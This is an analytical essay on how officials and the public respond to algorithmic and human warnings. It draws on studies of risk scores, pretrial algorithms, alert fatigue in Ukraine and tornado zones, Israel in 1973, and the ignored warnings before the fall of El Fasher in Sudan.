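People can also accept a machine's advice only when it suits them, which researchers call selective adherence. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust, unlike in the Israeli study.

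Prejudice can also affect whether people follow a prediction. In a series of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They did not generally defer to the prediction, but they were more inclined to follow it when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

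These participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the bias did not appear. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that public authorities had used to investigate childcare benefits. The researchers suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more careful, so it is unknown whether officials would show the bias in ordinary times.

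Selective adherence would be a serious problem in conflict warning, where governments have strong beliefs about who is dangerous. A ministry might act quickly on a forecast of violence by a group it already distrusts and dismiss an equally strong forecast about an ally's army. Its overall rate of following forecasts could still look reasonable. An auditor would find the bias only by comparing how the ministry responded to forecasts of similar strength about different countries and groups.

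### When the risk score was wrong

In a rare case from child protection, officials worked with faulty scores without knowing it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect need investigation. From August 2016 a computer gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

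The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and her co-authors calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Of all the cases marked mandatory, workers sent 66 percent for investigation, compared with 57 percent of those marked mandatory by mistake.

Workers showed only some resistance to errors of commission. They still investigated most of the wrongly marked cases, though many of these may have warranted investigation anyway, since the office investigated about 45 percent of all cases.

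Workers did better at avoiding errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not test. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. When investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second group. So the workers had noticed real danger that the displayed score understated.

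They could do this because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer workers would do as well. The same doubt applies to conflict analysts. Someone who has followed a country for ten years may notice that a forecast is too low, but an analyst who knows the country only through the model has nothing to compare the forecast with.

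A later trial shows that people can benefit from a score without obeying it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether teams of social workers had access to a risk score when discussing each of 4,681 reported families. When a score was available, the teams looked at it in at least 73 percent of decisions. Children in families with available scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group.

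The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or sending more investigators to the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other facts, such as a recent change in a family with a long history. Anyone who measured only how often the teams followed the score would have concluded that the tool had failed. A conflict forecast could be useful in the same way, by prompting decision makers to look more closely at a country and ask the embassy a better question.

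### Judges who overrode the algorithm

US courts have the best data on overrides. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or set conditions such as bail, and in many places an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the researchers randomly chose the cases where the judge would see the algorithm's recommendation.

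The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75 percent of the cases where the judge saw it and about 70 percent of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, and the rest of the agreement would have happened anyway. If a defence ministry reported following its warning system three times out of four, readers could likewise mistake agreement for deference.

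The judge overrode 48 percent of the recommendations to demand cash bail and only 11 percent of the recommendations to release without it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found a similar pattern among judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release. If a recommendation to detain or demand cash bail counts as a warning, judges in both places rejected about half of the warnings they received.

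In Dane County, seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges did not look worse just for being lenient.

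About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, such as defendants' mental health and drug problems. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address. They also became harsher after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A minister who reads a forecast a week after a surprise attack elsewhere may be prone to the same mistake.

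A high override rate can reflect good or bad judgment, and only outcomes can show which. Outcomes are hard to establish because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or whether war would have broken out if an envoy had not been sent. The researchers got around this with random assignment, or with the near-random way that courts assign cases to judges. Governments do not assign crises to officials at random, which makes these methods hard to use for conflict warnings.

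In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research on judges and found frequent overrides, small effects on decisions and no sign of over-reliance. They cite one study in which the scores' influence faded over time. But Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, possibly because the recommendations protected judges from blame.

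### Which error is more common, and which costs more

The field records suggest that professionals often override machines and rarely follow them blindly. But the screeners and judges had their own information about each case, and most had some time to think. The crew that had six minutes before the Iranian missiles landed had much less of both. A minister with a monthly forecast has plenty of time but may know little about the country. The court records are probably a better guide to how that minister would act than to how the crew would.

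The balance of errors also depends on how often the machine's alarms are wrong. A hypothetical officer rejects 30 percent of correct alarms and follows 30 percent of false ones. If 90 out of 100 alarms are correct, the officer rejects 27 correct alarms and follows 3 false ones. If only 14 are correct, as in the invented system that watched 200 countries, the officer rejects about 4 correct alarms and follows about 26 false ones. The same habits can therefore make an officer look stubborn or gullible, depending on how many of the alarms are correct.

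Following a false alarm is not necessarily a mistake either, as the example of the envoy showed. For slow forecasts, where the first steps are small and reversible, rejecting a correct warning is usually worse than following a false one. The same is true of an alarm that tells troops to take shelter, because they lose some sleep if they follow a false one, but following a correct one may save their lives.

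Following a wrong warning becomes the worse error when the response is an attack. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship, they might have started a fight over cargo that was not there, while taking a few hours to check the report would have done little harm. A leader who launches nuclear missiles on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Dismissing a real attack may mean losing cities, weapons and the chance to respond before impact, but a country whose forces can survive the first strike can still retaliate.

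Nuclear warning therefore combines time pressure, which encourages over-reliance, with the response that would do the most harm if it were mistaken. The Israeli results offer some hope that people become more sceptical when acting would harm more people, although those soldiers were not facing incoming missiles. Training has to be specific about the action as well as the machine, because an order to distrust every alarm might prevent a mistaken launch but would also keep troops from taking shelter.

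## Why repeated warnings lose their force

The experiments with soldiers and students mostly tested how people respond to a single piece of advice, but a wartime warning system issues thousands of warnings to the same people. The Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua, on its page *#повітряні тривоги* ("air-raid alerts"), counts 74,768 alerts across the country between February 2022 and the end of January 2026, or about 52 a day. People often respond less after many warnings or false alarms, an effect called warning fatigue.

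### Disbelief, overload and habituation

At least three different causes can produce the same result, in which the siren sounds and few people move.

Repeated warnings may lose their force because people stop believing them. The town of Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam whose alarm had gone off by mistake six times by August 2023, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. If disbelief is the cause, people should respond least where false alarms are most common, and more accurate alarms should lead them to respond again.

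Overload can weaken the response even if every alert is correct, because people receive more alerts than they can attend to. Britons interviewed for *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* said government announcements during the pandemic were impossible to keep up with. Overload should get worse as the number of alerts rises and ease soon after it falls. Making alerts more accurate would reduce overload only if it also reduced their number.

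People can also get used to a persistent danger, which is called habituation. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes Ukrainians who ignore the sirens after four years of war, and a six-year-old girl who began to panic at them only after a blast hit her home. Habituation should increase the longer people live in danger, however accurate the sirens are, and a near miss should reverse it. The remedy is new information that makes the danger feel real again.

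Some people who ignore a siren are weighing the disruption of sheltering against the danger. Zoh, Kelm and Garasym (2026) reported in *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv* that alerts broke the working day into short stretches after Russia stepped up its drone attacks on the city in late August 2026. Going to a shelter several times a day takes far more time than going once a month, so under the cost-loss rule a person might reasonably stop going if the chance of a hit nearby is small enough.

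### Seventeen million phones in Ukraine

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) provides the best measurement of alert fatigue in wartime. The study used location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60 percent of Ukraine's connected population, to examine more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. It compared how far the devices moved in the 10 minutes before each alert and the 30 minutes after. Movement increased sharply after alerts, but the increase was much smaller from July to September than earlier in the war.

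Finding shelter closer to hand does not seem to explain why people moved less. The phones also recorded altitude, which dropped after alerts in March and April as people went underground. By late summer, it barely changed after alerts. Movement also declined just as much among people at least 100 metres from home, who could not have been sheltering in their own hallways.

To test whether people responded less because they had stopped believing the alerts, Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts by how often recent alerts in the same area had been false. The response weakened about equally whether false alerts had been more or less frequent. It weakened somewhat more among people who had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert.

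This is good evidence that disbelief was not the main cause, but it cannot distinguish overload from habituation, since long hours under alert can produce both. On days when the government also issued a nationwide warning about Russian plans, people responded about 50 percent more strongly to alerts than they did to similar alerts on other days. This points towards habituation, because an extra message should make overload worse. However, the nationwide warnings cited credible intelligence, which may have persuaded doubters, and they came around national commemorations, when people may already have been more afraid.

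Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's responses to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties. That equals 35 to 45 percent of the casualties recorded, or roughly a quarter to a third of those that would otherwise have occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided another 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties. These estimates are rough because they assume that moving after an alert protected people as much later in the war as it seemed to at the start.

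### When crying wolf matters

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

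Casualties are only indirect evidence that people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of the event what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. In most areas more than half of the warnings were false, yet about 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. It is unclear why people would react to a rate they do not seem to know. They may have learned to distrust warnings without being able to say why, or those counties may differ in some other way.

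Other surveys found no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. Neither their county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted who took protective action. But the average respondent lived in a county where almost 90 percent of warnings were false, and for about 30 percent of respondents every warning had been false. Such a survey is unlikely to show how people behave when warnings are usually right.

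Experiments can vary the false alarms directly. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, analysed the decisions of 354 students who managed road salting over 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. Most students received computer advice, and LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the computer advised salting.

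| Chance of frost needed for advice to salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

In an experiment that LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, a computer's frost advice influenced students more at the 20 and 30 percent settings than at 10 percent, where false alarms were most common. At 40 percent the advice had no more influence than at 10 percent, perhaps because the computer missed most of the frosts at that setting. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect of false alarms moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

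Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018) helps explain when the effect appears. In its experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. As wrong forecasts accumulated, students became less willing to follow advice that went against their usual choice, but they still followed advice that agreed with it. When protection was expensive, they usually went without it, so wrong forecasts made them ignore advice to buy it. When it was cheap, they usually bought it, and wrong forecasts made them ignore advice that they could safely go without it.

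Wrong forecasts therefore seem to make people return to what they would have done without a forecast. The effect should be strongest when responding to a warning requires an expensive break from routine, such as mobilising an army, and weaker when the response is cheap or habitual. It should also be stronger when people quickly learn that each warning was wrong. Students in both experiments saw the result after every round, whereas a family in a tornado shelter may never find out whether a tornado touched down a few miles away. This could be why the effect appears more readily in experiments than in surveys.

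### Doctors and their alerts

Medicine has decades of experience with professionals who receive computer warnings all day. Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug could harm the patient. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. Fatigue does not explain every override, since a doctor may already know about the risk and plan to monitor it.

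Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to study why clinicians disregard alerts. The clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which suggests overload more than habituation. Intelligence officers who receive many regional alerts at once work in similar conditions, though nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of them.

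### Israel before the war of October 1973

Governments can tire of warnings too. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after several earlier alarms had come to nothing. All of these warnings came from spies, a foreign king, and analysts who studied troop movements, rather than from computers.

President Anwar Sadat of Egypt declared 1971 the "year of decision", and it passed without a war. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for it. Under an alert called Blue-White, the army formed new units faster and improved its readiness, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. No attack came, and the army stood down in August. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt postponed a real attack or never intended one that spring.

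In late September King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Egypt began a large exercise beside the Suez Canal on 1 October. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report on. Soviet families then began leaving Egypt and Syria. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert on 5 October, but Zeira still considered war unlikely and the government left most of the reserves at home. Israel's leaders were convinced that war would start on 6 October only in the early hours of that day, when they received word from an Egyptian source. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, when mobilisation was barely under way.

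Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Zeira believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, later criticised this theory. Zeira had doubted the warnings even before the spring alert, so that false alarm cannot have caused his doubts. But the quiet summer made him look right, and Elazar's caution began to look wasteful. Egypt's deception plan also relied on the fact that Israeli analysts had seen its troops gather at the canal many times without attacking.

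Much of this would also apply to machine warnings. Ministers would still remember what the last mobilisation cost, and whoever had argued against it would still gain credit. Fatigue would not affect a forecasting model, but retraining it on years of exercises that ended peacefully could lower its estimates too. Because a model, unlike a spy, can repeat its warning every month at almost no cost, overload is also more likely.

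An enemy could also create false alarms by breaking into the system. *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) reports that in November 2026 hackers sent 122 false alerts in seven minutes through Ukraine's air-raid app. Nobody has established who did it or why, but an attacker who did this often enough could teach people to ignore real alerts.

### Testing the remedies

Issuing fewer alerts is the natural remedy for overload. Hospitals can remove repeated reminders without hiding any new danger. Raising the alarm threshold is riskier because more real dangers go undetected. Since 2012, US forecasters have reduced false tornado alarms but have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice, according to Lim and colleagues. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse, would not reduce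 casualties.

Israel has narrowed the areas where sirens sound, so that fewer people hear an alarm for a missile heading elsewhere. An official told The Media Line that the purpose was to keep public trust (*Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*). But working out where a missile will land takes time, which leaves people less warning. According to Israel National News, sirens in central Israel could give people two and a half minutes instead of one and a half if the military did not wait for greater certainty. Missed attacks also create pressure to sound more alarms. After a drone killed four soldiers in October 2024, the military adjusted its air defences and false alarms surged, as Bob (2025) describes in *Why is the air force getting so many false rocket siren alarms?*.

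Tiered alerts can give early notice without demanding the full response every time. Israel introduced four stages in June 2025. Ynetnews' *Home Front Command* lists them as a notice 15 to 30 minutes before expected fire, a loud phone message at launch, a siren 90 seconds before impact, and an all-clear. Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *Protective Spaces Survey* (2026) found that about two-thirds of Israelis follow the official guidance on when to leave shelter. This is encouraging, but it does not show that tiers work better than a single siren, and people may learn to ignore the early notices if most are not followed by an attack. Conflict forecasts could use a lower tier for sending an envoy and a higher one for sending troops.

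Stating probabilities has the best experimental support. When the computer advised salting at a 20 percent chance of frost, students who also saw the probability had an average expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. The lowest possible expected cost was $920, so showing the probability closed almost half the gap. Raising the threshold to 30 percent, which reduced false alarms, made no significant difference. In Bolton and Katok's game, when protection was expensive but worth buying, students bought it 62 percent of the time after a recommendation alone and 88 percent of the time when they saw the probability. False alarms still reduced their response, but by less.

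The participants were students playing for small sums. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of frost was between about 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile. This matters for conflict because many useful warnings of war would carry probabilities in that range or lower. LeClerc got the best decisions by giving both the probability and the advice, so a ministry might do well to put the probability beside the action it justifies.

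Explaining each false alarm afterwards is often recommended but has rarely been tested directly. Bolton and Katok explained in advance how they calculated their recommendations, and it barely helped. Other research suggests that explaining a particular error could work better. Trainor and colleagues found that many people distinguish between false alarms that were justified at the time and those that were not, yet the US weather service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false or why. LeClerc cites research in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause.

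The right explanation for an apparent false alarm depends on what went wrong. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. The authorities could identify that error and prevent a repeat. After May 1973 passed without an Egyptian attack, Israel's leaders needed to know whether Egypt had postponed an attack or never planned one, because a postponement would have been a reason to take the next warning more seriously.

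## Where warnings stop inside governments and international bodies

Benjamin Siman-Tov warned of an Egyptian attack in 1973, but his superior did not pass the warning on. Warnings of mass violence now often reach ministers and the UN Security Council, but governments still fail to act on many of them. Researchers call this failure the warning-response gap.

Before a warning leads to action, someone has to issue it, and others have to receive it, believe it, rank it against other crises, choose a response and have the authority to carry it out. Saying that a government "ignored" a warning hides which step failed, and different people could explain a failure at each step.

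| Step | What can stop the warning | Who could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | An analyst waits for certainty or softens the wording | The analyst, and whoever set the reporting rules |
| Receipt | The report goes to an office that cannot use it | The desk officer and their manager |
| Belief | The reader doubts the source or has heard it all before | The official who assessed the report |
| Ranking | Other crises look more urgent | The minister or department head who set priorities |
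| Choice of response | No option looks workable, or the easiest one wins | Those who drafted the options and those who chose |
| Authority to act | Another ministry refuses, or a state uses its veto | The minister, or the states that voted |

At the ranking step, officials weigh a possible war against wars that have already begun. The NYU Center on International Cooperation cites International Monetary Fund research that found a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. But most of that return goes to people outside the donor country, so it may not persuade the donor's finance minister.

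At a hearing in the British parliament in June 2026, Kate Ferguson of the charity Protection Approaches said that British officials tend to ask for more evidence when a crisis is coming (International Development Committee, *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026). Such a request sends the warning back to the first step without anyone having to put a refusal on record.

### From a risk score to a meeting

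In most institutions, a forecast mainly affects which countries officials discuss. The European Union's research centre calculates a statistical risk index, which the diplomatic service considers alongside intelligence and the views of its experts. Officials and member states then pick a few countries, EU staff write a fuller assessment of each, and the diplomatic service proposes measures and follows them up. In Germany, the foreign ministry's data unit, PREVIEW, supplies maps and risk analyses to the country desks, and a working group of several ministries discusses countries of concern.

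At the UN, officials from different departments meet regularly to review each region and can refer a worrying case to the Secretary-General's senior committee. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council, but only the Council can send peacekeepers with a mandate to use force, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

The African Union's early warning staff monitor news and field reports from a situation room in Addis Ababa. They report to the head of the AU's commission and to its Peace and Security Council, where the governments that decide on a response may be neighbours or allies of the government the warning concerns. ECOWAS sends warnings to its commission and has set up national centres in some member states, so that the response to a local dispute need not wait for a regional summit.

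In all these channels, a model can put a country on the agenda, but officials decide in private whether to keep it there. An outsider who saw the model's list would still not know why they had dropped a country.

This also makes it hard to find out whether a forecast has ever changed a decision. No government appears to have published a case in which a conflict model led it to act when it otherwise would not have. Jenny Chapman, the UK's minister for development and Africa, gave the committee an example of early diplomacy, but she did not say a model was involved. At the start of 2026, conflict in Ethiopia's Tigray region and on the border with Eritrea looked imminent to her department. She raised it with every Ethiopian minister she met, and by June it looked less imminent, though she would not claim to have prevented it.

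### The warnings about El Fasher

El Fasher is the capital of North Darfur, in western Sudan. In April 2023, war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias behind the Darfur genocide twenty years earlier. The record of the warnings about the city is unusually detailed because the person who gave many of them later testified to Parliament.

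Nathaniel Raymond directs the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health, which uses satellite images and public information to detect threats to civilians. Raymond (2026) states in *Written Testimony* that the lab tracked RSF attacks across Darfur and concluded by July 2023 that El Fasher was a likely target. As many as 1.5 million people had sought safety in the city and surrounding camps, most of them from the Fur and Zaghawa ethnic groups.

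At a private briefing for the Security Council that month, British diplomats asked Raymond what could prevent a massacre. He proposed moving a brigade of UN peacekeepers from South Sudan before the dry season began about four months later and RSF trucks could use the roads again. He admitted the Council was unlikely to do it.

In November 2023 the lab concluded that an assault was imminent. It gave up US government funding in January 2024 so it could warn independently. On 16 April it reported arson in nine villages west of the city and declared that a siege had begun. The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege, and it briefed British officials and ministerial staff more than two dozen times over the whole period.

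In May 2024 Raymond told Foreign Office staff that the lab had tracked phones from RSF bases, including one that had travelled to Abu Dhabi when no commercial flight was available. He took this as evidence that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was supporting the RSF, which the UAE denies. By his account, officials asked the lab to publish the data because the UAE was pressing the British government not to confront it. The lab withheld the phone data so it could keep tracking the RSF, and published evidence about weapons instead.

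In June the Security Council adopted a UK-drafted resolution demanding an end to the siege. Raymond told the committee that satellite images then showed RSF vehicles stopping, and that tens of thousands of people escaped during the pause. A confidential source said the UAE had ordered the halt. Raymond said the attack resumed once the RSF and the UAE concluded that nobody would enforce the resolution. If he is right, outside pressure could work, at least for a while.

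Britain held a general election in July. Ferguson said the campaign interrupted work that the outgoing minister, Andrew Mitchell, had started, because election rules limit what ministers can do. She had just sent him a list of people to call.

Later that year, probably in September, the Foreign Office considered four ways of doing more to protect civilians across Sudan. *UK aid to Sudan*, an October 2025 report by the UK's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), describes them. The UK could help establish an international protection mechanism, support protection led by local people, work on accountability and with armed groups, or add protection to its humanitarian aid. The Foreign Office chose the last, which ICAI called the least ambitious, and gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for protection and other activities. Staff told ICAI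 that an overstretched country team could not take on a complex new programme.

In November 2024 Russia vetoed another Security Council resolution on protecting civilians, which the UK and Sierra Leone had drafted and all 14 other members supported.

Early in 2025 Raymond warned staff travelling with David Lammy, then foreign secretary, about the threat to Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher that held at least 500,000 people. The RSF overran the camp in April, while Lammy was hosting a conference on Sudan in London. Raymond's lab knew of no British statement on the attack. By September, satellite images showed more than 50 shell strikes on another camp in under two weeks and 190 new graves in one cemetery, according to Dabanga's *Yale HRL*.

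On 26 September the lab told Britain's mission to the UN that the city was about to fall. The lab gave an official there a draft cable to London, which called for immediate plans to deal with a genocidal killing. Raymond believes the official sent the cable but does not know for certain.

El Fasher fell a month later. The UN human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died within days, and Raymond's lab estimates that the RSF may have murdered as many as 60,000 in October and November. A UN fact-finding mission found that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide.

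### "Warn once"

Raymond also told the committee that in 2024 the Foreign Office had asked his lab to warn only once that the city was falling, and only when the lab was sure. Ferguson remembered a similar message about not crying wolf.

Such a rule sets the alarm threshold close to 100 percent, which is far too high for a step as modest as a public statement or an evacuation plan. It also uses up the time a warning gives people to act. By the time anyone can be sure that a city is falling, peacekeepers can no longer reach it and civilians may no longer be able to leave.

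But the officials had some reason to be wary. The lab had judged an assault imminent in November 2023, and the city held out for almost two more years. An official who had heard that judgment might fairly have wondered what "imminent" meant in September 2025. The June 2024 resolution may have caused part of the delay. If so, the earlier warning looked premature partly because governments had acted on it.

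### What the machines contributed

People, rather than machines, produced the warnings about El Fasher. They used satellite images and commercial data on where phones had been, but they decided where to look, worked out what a line of burnt villages meant, and wrote the conclusions themselves. They expected the RSF to kill Fur and Zaghawa civilians because they had already documented its killings of the Masalit in West Darfur.

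The technology still mattered a great deal because it let the lab count graves and shell craters in a besieged city from another continent and repeat the count every few days.

A statistical forecast would have been a poor substitute for this work. The figures from VIEWS would cover the battle between the RSF and the army, but not the massacre of civilians that followed. A forecast of many deaths in North Darfur would not have identified who was in danger or which road they might use to escape. Officials could also ask Raymond what he would do, as the British diplomats did in July 2023, whereas a forecast of monthly deaths includes no advice on how to respond.

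### Four explanations, tested on El Fasher

Raymond blames a lack of political will. He told the committee that the British government put its relationship with the UAE above preventing genocide, and that he saw no difference between the Conservative and Labour governments. Pramendorfer (2026), in *Written submission for the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes*, argues more generally that the UK has good internal systems for spotting atrocities, but that acting on what they produce is a political choice the UK too often puts off.

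The request to publish the phone data is better evidence of a lack of will than the failure itself. If Raymond's account is accurate, the officials believed the information and wanted someone else to take the risk of using it. Chapman rejected his conclusion, although she had not yet read his testimony. She said that about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan and that the UK could lose its influence if it publicly accused one of them. She also doubted that naming the UAE would have had much effect.

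Alexander George and Jane Holl put more weight on the design of warnings. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), they argued that warnings often fail because nobody has linked them to responses that policymakers could use. The July 2023 briefing fits this well, since even Raymond thought the Council would reject the proposed response. The September 2025 briefing fits too, since by Raymond's account the British official there despaired at the lack of options from London. But the Foreign Office had four options in 2024, so a lack of options cannot explain its choice that year.

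In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on how credible the source is and how open the recipient is to the message. Ferguson's evidence gives this some support. She described a long-standing reluctance within the Foreign Office's Sudan team to accept the idea of atrocity prevention. But Raymond said the department's small atrocity prevention team believed the warnings and tried everything it could. Persuading that team was not enough, because it had too little power. Nobody outside government knows what the ministers believed.

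The fourth explanation is fragmented responsibility. The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists it among the causes of inaction, along with weak political will and institutional inertia. In October 2026 the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, an independent body of lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers, found that the UK had no dedicated minister for atrocity prevention, no clear budget and no coherent framework for turning early warnings into timely action.

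Nobody has publicly identified who chose the least ambitious of the 2024 options. Chapman, who became Africa minister only in September 2025, told the committee that she did not think ministers had ever failed to take the most ambitious course on Sudan, and asked whether anyone had put those options to ministers at all. She said that a minister who makes a decision is responsible for it. But if officials made this choice without asking a minister, Parliament has nobody to question under that principle. Ferguson called that possibility an "undemocratic overstep".

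Each explanation implies a different remedy, so whether a remedy worked is a rough test of the explanation behind it. If disbelief had been the main obstacle, more evidence should have helped, but two dozen briefings seem to have changed little. More staff may have helped. ICAI reported in 2026 that the Foreign Office had enlarged its Sudan teams, protected their funding for three years and put a senior official in charge. The Foreign Office was also pursuing more of the 2024 options, including protection led by local people. However, ministers were paying much more attention to Sudan after the massacre, so the extra staff may not be the reason. Staffing also depends partly on political will, and ministers had already declared Sudan a priority in 2024 while its country team was overstretched.

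The International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI) cited an April 2026 report in The Guardian that budget cuts had closed a UK Foreign Office unit that monitored early signs of atrocities.

A second test came in June 2026, when the RSF gathered around El Obeid, another Sudanese city. The United States, the UN and aid groups all warned of atrocities. Michelle Gavin of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) that the world was about to repeat its mistakes. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told the committee that staff had foreseen the danger and London had quickly sent instructions to its embassies.

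The British response was more visible this time. The government's account in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026) lists an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council, an inquiry that followed from it, and joint statements with dozens of partners. It mentions no measure against the countries that arm the two sides. So once officials believed the warning and had clearer roles, they took more of the easier steps but still not the hardest one, at least in public. Lack of political will explains this better than the other three theories do, although fragmented responsibility better explains why nobody has had to answer for the choice in 2024. Only the internal papers could show what ministers saw, and Raymond has asked for a parliamentary inquiry to examine them.

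### Triggers that do not wait for a decision

A preset trigger is an agreement, made before a crisis, that a forecast above a certain level will automatically release money or call a meeting. In the flood scheme in Bangladesh, the UN and its partners had to settle which forecast would count, what the aid agencies would do and who would pay while the river was still low. Once the forecast crossed the agreed level and analysts had checked it, they did not have to debate those decisions again.

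This suits floods because instruments measure the river, everyone soon finds out whether the forecast was right, and the forecast does not affect the river. In a conflict, armed groups and governments can stage or hide attacks to change the forecast.

Sovereignty is another obstacle. Aid agencies depend on the government of the country at risk for visas and permission to travel, so they may not want a scheme under which that government is automatically accused of endangering its own people.

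The data are also much easier to dispute. A death toll can remain uncertain even after months of investigation, as in El Fasher, where estimates include 6,000 and 60,000 deaths, though for different periods. A government that did not want to pay could cite a lower estimate.

These objections are strongest when the trigger releases a lot of money or sends troops. A mistaken trigger does much less harm if it only requires a minister to hold a meeting and record a decision. At the middle threshold, the hypothetical system covering 200 countries would trigger about 23 meetings a year, or one every 16 days. At the low threshold it would trigger about 63, and ministers would probably start sending their deputies.

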